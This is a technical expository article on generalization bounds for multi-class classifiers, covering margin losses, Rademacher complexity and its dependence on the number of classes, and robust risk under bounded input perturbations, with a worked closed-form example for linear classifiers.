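# Bounding the natural and robust error of multi-class classifiers with margin losses and Rademacher complexity

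## Scores, margins and the two kinds of risk

A multi-class classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of k classes, such as the kinds of object it may show. Its error rate on the training examples is easy to compute, but its usefulness depends on the probability that it errs on a new input from the same source. Statistical learning theory gives upper bounds on that probability from a finite sample. Since about 2018, researchers have also proved such bounds for the harder case where an adversary may slightly alter each new input before the classifier receives it. These altered inputs, called adversarial examples, can make an otherwise accurate neural network err with high confidence, even when a person notices no change in the image.

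The robust case needs its own theory because robustness on the training set carries over poorly to new inputs. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained on adversarial examples correctly classified about 96% of the perturbed training images but only 47% of the perturbed test images. Training methods from 2020 and 2021 did better, with roughly 80% accuracy in training and 60% in testing, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022). The difference between a risk on the whole population and the same risk on the training sample is called the generalization gap.

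### Score functions and the margin

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a vector of d numbers and y is the true class. A score function h(x, y) rates how well class y fits input x, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With only two classes, labelled +1 and −1, we need just one real-valued function h(x), whose sign gives the prediction and whose size gives the confidence. The confidence margin is y·h(x), which is positive exactly when the sign of h(x) matches y.

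For k classes the margin compares the true class with its best competitor:

M(x, y) = h(x, y) − max over y' ≠ y of h(x, y').

The binary margin y·h(x) is a special case. If class +1 has the score h(x)/2 and class −1 has the score −h(x)/2, then the true class's score minus the other class's score is y·h(x).

Suppose a three-class classifier gives an input the scores 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3, and class 1 is the true class. Class 2 has the higher score of the two wrong classes, so the margin is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6.

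Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, consider an adversary who wants to cause any error at all. This adversary succeeds as soon as one rival's score reaches that of the true class, so the margin M(x, y) compares the true class with its highest-scoring rival. If that difference is positive, the other k − 2 differences are positive too. Comparing the true class with the average of its rivals would miss some errors. For example, if the true class scores 2.0 and its rivals score 2.1 and −5.0, the rivals average −1.45, far below the true class, but the classifier is still wrong. An adversary with a fixed target class t has a task that is no easier, since h(x, y) − h(x, t) is never smaller than M(x, y). A guarantee against any error therefore covers every targeted attack too.

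The strongest rival can change as the input changes, so one has to find it again at the altered input. Suppose a small alteration lowers the scores of classes 1 and 2 to 1.0 and 0.4 and raises the score of class 3 to 1.1. Class 2, the original runner-up, is still 0.6 behind class 1, but class 3 now has the highest score.

### What the adversary may do

In the usual model, which Yin and colleagues set out, the training examples are clean. The adversary enters only after training, sees the finished classifier, and replaces each new input x by some x' from a ball around it,

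B(x, ε) = all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

The norm determines which changes to an input count as small. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change in any coordinate, so the adversary may change every pixel of an image by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, so the squared changes may sum to at most ε², and a large change in one pixel limits how much the others can change.

In high dimension, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is much larger than the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. It contains the ℓ2 ball, and its corners lie at Euclidean distance ε√d from the center. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, d = 784 and √d = 28, so an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1 can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 2.8. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is also given. Yin and colleagues treat the ℓ∞ case, and Xiao and colleagues allow any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

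### Natural, robust and boundary risk

Write M_ε(x, y) for the lowest margin that the adversary can reach, that is, the minimum of M(x', y) over all x' in B(x, ε). Three probabilities over a random example (x, y) follow from the two margins:

- natural risk: the probability that M(x, y) ≤ 0;
- robust risk: the probability that M_ε(x, y) ≤ 0;
- boundary risk: the probability that M(x, y) > 0 and M_ε(x, y) ≤ 0.

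Boundary risk covers the inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the adversary to push them across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced it for two classes, together with the identity

robust risk = natural risk + boundary risk.

The proof works for any k. Since x belongs to its own ball, M_ε(x, y) ≤ M(x, y), so every natural error is also a robust error. The remaining robust errors are those with M(x, y) > 0, which make up exactly the boundary event. The natural and boundary risks therefore add up to the robust risk. At ε = 0, the boundary risk is zero, so the natural and robust risks are equal.

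Zhang and colleagues define the boundary event equivalently, as a correctly classified x for which some x' in the ball has h(x)·h(x') ≤ 0. Because y² = 1, h(x)·h(x') equals the product of y·h(x) and y·h(x'). Since y·h(x) is positive when x is correctly classified, the product is zero or negative exactly when y·h(x') is.

The definitions above count a margin of exactly zero as an error in both risks. Bertolace and colleagues write "≤ 0" in their natural risk for k classes but "< 0" in the robust version, which breaks the identity. For example, a classifier that gives all classes the same score everywhere has a margin of zero at every point, so its natural risk would be 1 and its robust risk 0. Using "≤ 0" in both places fixes the definition.

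Natural and robust risk can differ widely despite this identity. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has natural risk 0, but every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so its boundary risk and robust risk are both 1. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half the inputs, but no perturbation changes its prediction. Its boundary risk is therefore 0, and its natural and robust risks are both 1/2, the lowest robust risk any classifier can reach here. The classifier with the lower natural risk thus has the higher robust risk, so a bound on natural risk alone, however tight, gives no useful bound on robust risk.

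The three scores from before illustrate this at a single input. Suppose that every score can move by up to 0.4 within the ball, and that the adversary can combine these moves in the worst way. The true class falls from 2.0 to 1.6, its rival rises from 1.4 to 1.8, and the margin drops from 0.6 to −0.2. The original input is classified correctly, but it counts as a robust error. The margin loses 0.8, twice the movement of a single score, because the true class and its rival can move towards each other. The input would be safe from every such combination only if the scores moved by less than 0.3.

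### From counting errors to a margin loss

Both risks are averages of a 0-1 error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues note that minimizing this error on a sample is NP-hard in general, even when ε = 0, so no efficient algorithm is known. The error also complicates statistical analysis, because it jumps at margin zero and ignores the size of the margin. Two classifiers with nearly identical scores can therefore have quite different errors, while a correct answer with margin 0.001 counts the same as one with margin 0.6, although a tiny change in the scores could make the first one wrong.

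The remedy is a margin surrogate loss, a continuous function of the margin that is never below the 0-1 error. Any upper bound on the average surrogate loss is then an upper bound on the error probability. The standard choice for these bounds is the ramp loss with margin level γ > 0:

φ(t) = 1 for t ≤ 0; 1 − t/γ for 0 < t < γ; 0 for t ≥ γ.

With γ = 1, the three-score example has a ramp loss of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on the clean input and a loss of 1 after the adversary lowers the margin to −0.2. With γ = 0.5, the clean loss is 0 because the margin of 0.6 exceeds γ.

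The ramp loss is at least the indicator of M ≤ 0, which marks a mistake, and at most the indicator of M ≤ γ, which also counts correct answers with too little margin. Yin and colleagues use the lower bound to relate the loss to the error probability, and the upper bound to replace the average loss on the sample with the fraction of examples whose margin is at most γ.

A small γ makes the ramp φ follow the 0-1 error closely but also makes it steep. Its slope is 1/γ, so φ is 1/γ-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the margin changes the loss by at most 1/γ times as much. This factor of 1/γ appears in the bound. The ramp is also not convex, so it is more useful for the statistical analysis than for training. Bertolace and colleagues instead use a shifted hinge loss, which is convex but can exceed 1.

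### Rademacher complexity and the uniform bound

The average loss of a classifier fixed in advance converges to its population value by the law of large numbers. This argument does not cover a trained classifier, because training selects it to do well on the same sample. The usual solution is to bound the gap between sample and population loss for all classifiers in the class at once. This bound depends on how rich the class is, which Rademacher complexity measures.

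Let G be a class of functions, here the losses of all the classifiers under consideration, and let z₁, …, zₙ be the sample, with each zᵢ a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). Draw independent signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

Rad(G) = the average over the signs of [ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ].

For infinite classes, the maximum becomes a supremum. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, from *Foundations of Machine Learning* by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, interprets Rademacher complexity as how well the class can correlate, on average, with random noise on the sample.

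The empirical Rademacher complexity of a sample of two examples is easy to compute by hand. The table gives the largest value of (σ₁g(z₁) + σ₂g(z₂))/2 for each choice of signs, in three function classes of increasing size.

| Signs | One function, with losses (0, 1) | Two functions, (0, 1) and (1, 0) | All four patterns of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +, − | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
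| −, + | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −, − | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A single function has complexity 0 because it cannot adapt to the signs. A class that produces every pattern of losses has complexity 0.5 at any sample size.

The basic uniform bound turns this number into a guarantee. If every g in G takes values in [0, 1], then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent examples, all g in G satisfy at once

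population average of g ≤ sample average of g + 2 Rad(G) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The textbook proof bounds the largest gap between population and sample average over the class. Replacing one example changes this largest gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, a concentration result for functions with that property, keeps it within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of its mean with probability at least 1 − δ/2. To bound the mean, the proof introduces a second sample of the same size and writes the population average as the expected average on it. The two samples have the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other leaves the expectation unchanged. Multiplying each difference by a random sign either makes this swap or changes nothing, so the expectation stays the same. Splitting the signed sum into one part for each sample then bounds the mean by twice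 the expected complexity. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the expected complexity with the one computed on the actual sample. Because the complexity is multiplied by 2, this step adds two more copies of the square root, for a total of three.

The last term seldom makes the bound too loose to be useful. With δ = 0.05, it is about 0.13 for n = 1,000 and about 0.018 for n = 50,000. The bound's usefulness depends on the complexity term. For the richest class in the table, 2 Rad(G) is 1, which makes the bound vacuous because an error probability can never exceed 1. Yin and colleagues point to a converse result showing that the largest gap over the class is, up to constants, of the same order as the complexity, so the complexity term is not just an artefact of the proof. However, that result concerns the worst classifier in the class, and the one that training selects may have a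 much smaller gap.

Constants differ between papers. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved an early bound of this kind for Lipschitz margin losses in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, but they define complexity with 2/n instead of 1/n and take an absolute value inside the maximum. For losses in [0, B], Yin and colleagues multiply both the complexity term and the confidence term by B. Xiao and colleagues multiply only the confidence term by B, which follows from dividing the losses by B, applying the bound and multiplying back. The two versions agree for the ramp loss, where B = 1.

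A further tool makes the complexity of a loss class manageable. The contraction inequality, which Bartlett and Mendelson credit to Ledoux and Talagrand, allows one to strip off the outer loss function: if φ is L-Lipschitz, then

Rad(φ ∘ F) ≤ L · Rad(F),

where φ ∘ F contains the functions φ(f(z)) for f in F. (Bartlett and Mendelson have an extra factor of 2, which comes with their absolute value.) The proof treats one sign at a time. Averaging over σ₁ = +1 and σ₁ = −1 produces a maximum over pairs f and g that contains the difference φ(f(z₁)) − φ(g(z₁)). This is at most L·|f(z₁) − g(z₁)|. The rest of the expression does not change when f and g trade places, so the absolute value can go, and what remains is the same average with L·f in place of φ(f) at the first example. Repeating the step for the other n − 1 examples gives the inequality.

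For the ramp loss L = 1/γ. The natural risk is therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every classifier in the class, at most

(share of the sample with M ≤ γ) + (2/γ) Rad(margins) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ),

provided that the choice of γ precedes the sample. Halving γ doubles the middle term and can only lower the first. The class "margins" contains the functions M(x, y), one for each h, and the maximum over k − 1 rivals inside them is where the number of classes enters.

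### The same theorem for the worst-case loss

The step to an adversary looks as if it should need a new theorem, since the altered inputs are no longer an independent sample from the original distribution. It needs none. Keep the clean examples as the sample and change the function instead. For each h, define the worst-case loss as the largest ramp loss over the ball. Because the ramp never increases with the margin, this is simply the ramp loss of the lowest margin:

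max over x' in B(x, ε) of φ(M(x', y)) = φ(M_ε(x, y)).

For a given h this is an ordinary function of the clean pair (x, y) with values in [0, 1], and nothing in the proof above depends on how such a function arises. The adversary's choice at one example depends on h and on that example alone, so the terms of the sample average stay independent for each fixed h. Yin and colleagues accordingly obtain the robust bound as a direct corollary. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has robust risk at most

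(share of the sample with M_ε ≤ γ) + 2 Rad(worst-case losses) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The first term requires the true minimum over the ball. An attack that searches for a bad x' may miss the worst one, and the share it finds is then too low to use in the bound.

The confidence term is the same as before, so the new difficulty is all in the middle term, the adversarial Rademacher complexity. It can differ from the natural complexity even when the classifiers agree on every clean training example. Suppose two classifiers both have loss 0 on each of two examples, but the adversary can defeat the first classifier only at example 1 and the second only at example 2. The natural losses are (0, 0) for both classifiers, with complexity 0. The worst-case losses are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with complexity 0.25, as in the middle column of the table. The complexity can also shrink. If the adversary defeats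 every classifier at every example, all worst-case losses equal 1 and the complexity is 0, though the robust bound is then vacuous because of its first term.

Contraction still removes the ramp, with the same factor of 1/γ, and leaves the class of lowest margins M_ε. It does not remove the minimum over the ball, because contraction applies to functions of the single value at xᵢ and the minimum depends on the scores throughout B(xᵢ, ε). According to Xiao and colleagues, this minimum is the obstacle for deep networks because the layer-by-layer arguments that bound the natural complexity need a fixed set of inputs, and the worst x' changes with the network.

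## The bound without an adversary, and where the number of classes enters

Evaluating the complexity of the margins M(x, y) in the natural-risk bound usually means reducing it to the complexity of the single-class score set Π₁(H). This set contains every function x ↦ h(x, y) with h a classifier in H and y a fixed class. Its complexity is easy to compute for many classifiers, but the reduction introduces a factor that grows with the number of classes k.

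The standard theorem reads as follows. Fix γ > 0 before drawing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H has natural risk at most

(share of the sample with M ≤ γ) + (4k/γ) Rad(Π₁(H)) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Rad here is the expected Rademacher complexity, so one square-root term is enough. The proof below works on any fixed sample, so the bound also holds with the empirical complexity and three square-root terms. The theorem assumes nothing about the form or size of the scores.

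### The proof

Contraction removes the ramp and introduces a factor of 1/γ, and the basic uniform bound introduces a factor of 2. It remains to show that the complexity of the margins is at most 2k Rad(Π₁(H)).

The maximum inside the margin leaves out the true class, so it runs over different classes at different examples. The lecture notes *Lecture-12*, from the Indian Institute of Science, get around this by capping the margin at 2γ:

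min(M(x, y), 2γ) = h(x, y) − max over all y' of [ h(x, y') − 2γ·1(y' = y) ].

The maximum now runs over all k classes, with the true class's score lowered by 2γ. If the true class still has the highest value, the right-hand side is 2γ. Otherwise another class has the highest value, and the right-hand side is M(x, y). For the earlier scores 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3, with class 1 as the true class and γ = 0.25, the lowered score is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. This is still above 1.4, so the capped margin is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The ramp loss is 0 in both cases because it is 0 for any margin of at least γ. The cap never changes the loss, since it only affects margins above 2γ and lowers them to 2γ.

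One line of the notes wrongly sets the capped margin to 2γ for every correctly classified example, which would turn the ramp loss into the plain training error. One could then make the complexity term arbitrarily small by increasing γ. Replacing 2γ with min(M, 2γ) makes the proof sound.

The capped margin is the true-class score minus the maximum. The best correlation of a difference with random signs is at most the sum of the best correlations of its two parts, and the minus sign does not matter because −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. We can therefore bound each part separately.

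**The true-class score costs a factor k.** The function (x, y) ↦ h(x, y) is not in Π₁(H), because the class changes from one example to the next. Write it as a sum over classes,

h(xᵢ, yᵢ) = Σ over y of h(xᵢ, y)·1(yᵢ = y),

and replace the indicator by (1 + sᵢ)/2, where sᵢ is +1 if yᵢ = y and −1 otherwise. For a fixed y, this gives half of Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ, y) plus half of Σ σᵢsᵢ h(xᵢ, y). The products σᵢsᵢ are again independent random signs, so each half contributes at most half of Rad(Π₁(H)). One class thus costs Rad(Π₁(H)), and k classes cost k times as much.

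**The maximum costs another factor k.** This step needs a lemma on maxima of function classes, which the first edition (2012) of *Foundations of Machine Learning* proves in full. If G contains all functions max(f₁, …, f_k) with each f_j from a class F_j, then

Rad(G) ≤ Rad(F₁) + … + Rad(F_k).

For two functions, max(f₁, f₂) = (f₁ + f₂ + |f₁ − f₂|)/2. The first two terms contribute at most half of Rad(F₁) and half of Rad(F₂). The absolute value is 1-Lipschitz, so by contraction the third term contributes at most the same amount, and the Rademacher complexity of the maximum is at most Rad(F₁) + Rad(F₂). Adding one function at a time extends the bound to k functions.

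The lemma can hold with equality. On two examples, let F₁ contain the value patterns (0, 0) and (1, 0), and let F₂ contain (0, 0) and (0, 1). Each has complexity 0.25. Taking the pointwise maximum of one pattern from F₁ and one from F₂ gives all four patterns of 0 and 1. Their complexity is 0.5 (see the table in the previous section), which is the sum of the complexities of F₁ and F₂.

In the capped margin, the j-th function inside the maximum is h(x, j) minus an offset of 2γ at the examples of class j. The offset is the same for every h, and a fixed function has an average correlation of zero with random signs, so it adds nothing to the Rademacher complexity. The maximum therefore has Rademacher complexity at most k Rad(Π₁(H)). The two bounds add up to 2k Rad(Π₁(H)), and multiplying by 2/γ gives (4k/γ) Rad(Π₁(H)).

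The condition that γ be fixed in advance can be removed without loosening the bound much. Maximov and Reshetova (2015), in *Tight Risk Bounds for Multi-Class Margin Classifiers*, apply a margin bound at γ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with failure probabilities that shrink fast enough to have a small sum. Any γ up to 1 has a grid value between γ/2 and γ, so choosing γ after seeing the sample at most doubles the complexity term and adds √( log log₂(2/γ) / n ), which is about 0.006 for γ = 0.01 and n = 50,000.

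### The earlier quadratic form

The 2012 edition of the textbook has 2k²/γ where the theorem above has 4k/γ. Its proof splits the whole margin by label, including the maximum over the rivals. Each of the k resulting terms contains one true-class score and a maximum over k − 1 rivals, which together contribute k, so the total is k². The capped margin avoids this because its maximum has the same form at every example, and one application of the lemma covers all labels. The two bounds agree at k = 2, where both factors are 8/γ. At k = 10 they are 200/γ and 40/γ, and at k = 1,000 they are 2,000,000/γ and 4,000/γ.

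The second edition, Mohri et al. (2018), credits the quadratic bound to a 2002 paper by Koltchinskii and Panchenko and the linear one to Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed (2014), in *Multi-Class Deep Boosting*. That paper is about ensembles, which add up the scores of many simpler classifiers with non-negative weights α_t that sum to 1. For base scores between 0 and 1, its complexity term is

(8k/γ) Σ α_t Rad(Π₁(H_t)),

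where H_t is the family that supplies the t-th base classifier. The term averages the complexities by weight, so an ensemble can include a few very flexible members at little cost. If 90% of the weight is on a family with complexity 0.01 and 10% on one with complexity 0.05, the average is 0.014.

Kuznetsov and colleagues show that decision trees with N internal nodes have a single-class complexity of at most √( (4N + 2) log₂(d + 2) log(n + 1) / n ). With N = 10, d = 14 and n = 50,000, this is about 0.19. Even with γ = 1, the bound's factor of 8k raises it to about 15 for ten classes, so the computed bound is vacuous. In their boosting algorithm, they replace 8k with a tunable parameter and use the theorem as a guide to how heavily to penalize an ensemble for complex trees.

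### Linear classifiers with a limit on each class vector

A linear classifier has one weight vector w_j per class and the scores h(x, j) = w_j·x. Suppose that ‖w_j‖₂ ≤ Λ for every class and ‖x‖₂ ≤ r for every input. The best correlation of a single score with the signs is

max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ Λ of (1/n) w·Σ σᵢxᵢ = (Λ/n) ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖₂.

The mean of a length is at most the square root of its mean square. In that mean square the cross terms σᵢσⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ average to zero, which leaves Σ‖xᵢ‖₂² ≤ nr². Hence

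Rad(Π₁(H)) ≤ Λr/√n,

and the complexity term of the theorem becomes 4kΛr/(γ√n). The number of input dimensions d does not appear. The same argument covers kernel methods, which apply linear scores to a transformed input, with r as a bound on the length of that transformed input.

With n = 50,000 and Λr/γ = 1, the term is 0.18 for ten classes and 18 for a thousand. Increasing γ helps only until it reaches 2Λr. No margin can exceed that value, so from there on every training example counts as having too small a margin. Even at γ = 2Λr, the term is 2k/√n, which falls below 1 only when n exceeds 4k². That requires more than 400 examples for ten classes and more than 4 million for a thousand. The quadratic form would need more than k⁴ examples, which is a trillion for a thousand classes.

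Part of this dependence on the number of classes k comes from the proof. For linear scores with a separate norm limit for each class vector, the maximum over all class vectors splits into one maximum per class, and w_j is paired only with the n_j examples in class j. The true-class part is then at most (Λr/n) Σ √n_j, which is at most Λr√(k/n) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This reduces the factor for the true-class part from k to √k, but the lemma on maxima still gives a factor of k for the rival classes, so for large k the bound shrinks by only about half.

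### Treating the scores as one vector

The lemma on maxima replaces a maximum by a sum, although only one rival class determines the margin at each input. Vector contraction inequalities use this fact by treating the k scores at an input as one vector and measuring how much the margin can change when that vector changes.

Maurer's inequality, from *A Vector-Contraction Inequality for Rademacher Complexities* (2016), measures the movement by Euclidean length. When the score vector changes, the margin changes by at most the change in the true class's score plus the largest change in a rival's. This is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the whole change. The proof then follows that of ordinary contraction, one example at a time, with one extra ingredient. Khinchine's inequality says that the length of a vector v is at most √2 times the average of |σ₁v₁ + … + σ_k v_k| over random signs.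 Replacing the length by this average gives every class its own sign at every example:

Rad(margins) ≤ 2 × average over the signs of [ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢⱼ h(xᵢ, j) ].

If the classes have separate norm limits, the maximum again splits into k separate maxima, and the right-hand side is at most 2k Rad(Π₁(H)). This is the linear bound once more, by a different route. The gain appears only with a joint limit on all class vectors, Σ‖w_j‖₂² ≤ Λ². The maximum is then Λ times the length of the k vectors Σᵢ σᵢⱼxᵢ stacked into one. The mean square of that length is at most knr², so

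Rad(margins) ≤ 2Λr√(k/n).

The textbook's proposition on kernel classifiers does not achieve this gain. It assumes a joint limit, but its proof uses only the fact that this makes each ‖w_j‖ at most Λ, so the final bound is no better than it would be under a separate limit for each class.

The bound improves further when we measure changes in the scores by the maximum norm, the largest change in any one score. The margin changes by at most twice that amount. In *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2019) used Lipschitz continuity in this norm to reach a logarithmic dependence on k for the multi-class support vector machine of Crammer and Singer. That method penalizes Σ‖w_j‖₂² in training, so a joint limit on the weight vectors suits it.

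Covering numbers give a way to see why the dependence is logarithmic. The covering number of a class at accuracy η is the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within η, here at all sample points at once. Stack the k class vectors into one long vector of norm at most Λ. The score h(xᵢ, j) is the inner product of this vector with a long input that has xᵢ in the j-th block and zeros elsewhere. The problem has become an ordinary linear class evaluated at nk points, each of length at most r. The logarithm of its covering number is of order (Λr/η)² log(nk), leaving aside a term that depends weakly on η. Approximating every score to within η approximates every margin to within 2η. Dudley's chaining argument, which adds up the square root of this logarithm over finer and finer accuracies, then gives

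Rad(margins) of order (Λr/√n) · √log(nk) · log n.

Adding classes only increases the number of points at which the approximation must hold, and the covering number is not sensitive to this increase.

With separate limits, one has to approximate each class's scores separately. The covering numbers of the k classes then multiply, so their logarithms add, which puts a factor k under the square root. The 2017 version of *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* describes an early square-root bound by Zhang as ignoring how the components for different classes are related. Foster and Rakhlin's *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (2019) extends the square-root rate well beyond linear scores. Up to logarithms of n, the complexity of the margins is at most √k times the largest complexity that any single class's scores reach on any sample of size n. A logarithmic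 dependence on k therefore requires the joint limit as well as contraction in the maximum norm.

The next table gives the bound on Rad(margins) for linear classifiers, in units of Λr/√n.

| Method | Limit per class: every ‖w_j‖₂ ≤ Λ | Joint limit: Σ‖w_j‖₂² ≤ Λ² |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over classes | 2k | 2k |
| Maurer's inequality | 2k | 2√k |
| Covering in the maximum norm | √k times logarithms | logarithms only |

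The symbol Λ stands for a different assumption in each of the two columns. If each of k vectors has length Λ, their joint norm is Λ√k. So if a classifier needs class vectors of about the same length however many classes there are, its joint norm grows like √k, and substituting this into the logarithmic bound reintroduces a factor of √k. The logarithmic rate is a real gain only if the joint norm stays nearly constant as classes are added, for example because most class vectors are short.

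### Whether linear growth is unavoidable

Maximov and Reshetova argue that a bound based on Rademacher complexity alone cannot grow more slowly than k. The rates in the table seem at first to contradict this.

Their argument relies on an example in which inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to k + 1, divided into k pieces of length 1. The score of class j is −1 outside the j-th piece. Inside it, the score takes the values +1 and −1 and may switch between them at most t times. One additional class has a score of −1 everywhere, and every example carries that label. On the j-th piece, the highest rival score is the score of class j, since the other rival scores are all −1.

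They prove that for large enough t and n the complexity of the margins is at least 1 − η times the sum of the k score-class complexities, for any chosen η > 0. In this example the two are equal for every t. Each class's score can be chosen independently of the others, so the best correlations on the k pieces add up, and the constant parts average to zero against the random signs. The lemma on maxima is therefore tight here. The example doesn't show how much splitting by label loosens the bound, because it uses only one label.

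Working out the size of each term in the sum resolves the contradiction. If a score can vary only on its own piece, it can correlate with the signs of only the roughly n/k examples there. For a fixed number of switches, the largest signed sum over those examples is of order √(n/k), and dividing by n gives a complexity of order 1/√(nk). The sum over k classes is then of order √(k/n).

Suppose k = 100 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants. Each piece contains about 100 examples, so each score class has complexity √100/10,000 = 0.001, and the margins have complexity 0.1, which is k times as much. If all 10,000 examples fell into one piece, however, that piece's score class would have complexity √10,000/10,000 = 0.01, and 0.1 is only √k times as much. Maximov and Reshetova compare the margins with single scores on the actual sample, while Foster and Rakhlin use single scores on the worst sample,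 and the example fits the latter's rate exactly. A joint norm limit excludes such examples, because letting one class's score vary more leaves less room for the others to vary.

The optimality claim is thus correct for bounds that equal a constant times the complexity of the single-class score set on the sample and make no further assumptions. Maximov and Reshetova write that extra assumptions allow better rates, and they describe those behind Zhang's bound as not very restrictive. They object to that bound on the grounds that covering numbers in the maximum norm greatly overestimate the complexity in practice.

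Their upper bound is less well supported than their example. It bounds the complexity of the margins by the sum of the k score-class complexities, which is half the bound proved above. The printed proof adds one class at a time, but it drops the true-class score from examples whose class is already included. The halved constant therefore needs a further argument when k > 2. The linear rate in k still holds, because the capped margin proves it separately.

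The best dependence on k for general score classes remained open for some time. Guermeur (2016), in *Lp-norm Sauer-Shelah Lemma for Margin Multi-category Classifiers*, described it as unknown when the classifier satisfies only minimal conditions for learnability. His bounds grow like √k, according to the 2017 version of Lei and colleagues' paper. That version also mentions a logarithmic bound by Kontorovich and Weiss for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Maximov and Reshetova explain that this bound replaces part of the dependence on k with a dependence on the dimension of the input space.

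### From ten classes to a thousand

The growth rates matter little for ten classes but a great deal for a thousand. The table shows how much the k-dependent factor grows from ten classes to a thousand, and how much n must grow to offset it, since the complexity falls as 1/√n.

| Dependence on k | Increase from k = 10 to k = 1,000 | Increase in n that offsets it |
|---|---|---|
| k² | 10,000-fold | 100,000,000-fold |
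| k | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| √k | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| log k | 3-fold | 9-fold |

These ratios leave out constants and logarithms of n. They also assume that Λ, r and γ stay the same, which is a strong assumption for a classifier with a hundred times as many classes. In neural networks, for example, the norms of the weight matrices can depend on k. The constants matter when k is small. At k = 10 the explicit factor 4k equals 40, and a logarithmic bound with a large constant may well be worse. With an adversary, the dependence on k can be steeper than linear. For linear classifiers with a norm limit on each class vector, the bound of Yin and colleagues contains a term that grows like k^(3/2).

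*A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) treats a related problem with a very large number of classes. The task is to learn a representation, a map from inputs to vectors that places inputs of the same class close together. The loss compares an input with another of its own class and with q inputs from other classes, called negatives. An earlier analysis from 2025 required a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest class. If the rarest of a thousand classes has probability 1 in 100,000, the required number is a multiple of 100,000.

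Nong and Ledent reduce the requirement to the order of the larger of k and q, whatever the class probabilities, so a multiple of 1,000 suffices in this case if q is smaller. The earlier proof estimated the risk of every class equally well, whereas theirs allows larger errors for rare classes, which contribute little to the total risk. In the resulting bound, the gap between population and sample risk grows like √k. When there are many classes and all are rare, a different estimator reduces the requirement to the order of q, independent of k. This does not carry over to the margin bound, because the contrastive loss involves only q negatives at a time, while the margin takes the maximum over all k − 1 rivals.

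## Linear classifiers under bounded pixel changes

Finding the lowest margin M_ε within the ball is a hard optimization problem for most classifiers, but it has an exact solution for linear scores. The adversarial Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers is therefore almost as easy to compute as the natural one. Yin and colleagues used the exact solution to prove robust bounds under an ℓ∞ adversary, which can change every pixel by up to ε. Their upper and lower bounds on the complexity agree up to a constant for two classes, but they have only an upper bound for k classes, which grows like k^(3/2).

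### The worst-case margin in closed form

Each class j again has a weight vector w_j and the score h(x, j) = w_j·x. At an altered input x', the true class y leads a rival j by (w_y − w_j)·x'. This is a sum over pixels, so the adversary can choose the change to each pixel separately. The adversary lowers a pixel by ε where its entry in w_y − w_j is positive and raises it by ε where the entry is negative. Each change reduces the lead by ε times the absolute value of the entry, so the total reduction is ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values.

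The margin is the smallest lead over any rival. Minimizing over x' first and over rivals second gives the same value as the opposite order, so

M_ε(x, y) = min over j ≠ y of [ (w_y − w_j)·x − ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁ ].

With two classes and a single weight vector w, this becomes y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁.

Changing the pixels can change which wrong class scores highest. Let x = (1, 1) be a two-pixel input, with class vectors w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (0.7, 0.7) and w₃ = (−4.3, 4). The scores are 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3, as in the earlier example, and class 1 is the true class. Its lead over class 2 is 0.6, and the ℓ1 norm of w₁ − w₂ is also 0.6. Its lead over class 3 is 2.3, but the ℓ1 norm of w₁ − w₃ = (5.3, −3) is 8.3. With ε = 0.3, the worst-case leads are 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 over class 2 and 2.3 − 2.49 = −0.19 over class 3. The adversary therefore targets class 3 and moves the input to (0.7, 1.3), where class 3 scores 2.19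 and class 1 still scores 2.0.

Dividing the clean score gap for each other class by the ℓ1 norm of the corresponding weight difference gives the smallest ε at which that class can tie the predicted class's score. This ε is 1.0 for class 2 and about 0.28 for class 3, so pixel changes smaller than about 0.28 can't change the prediction.

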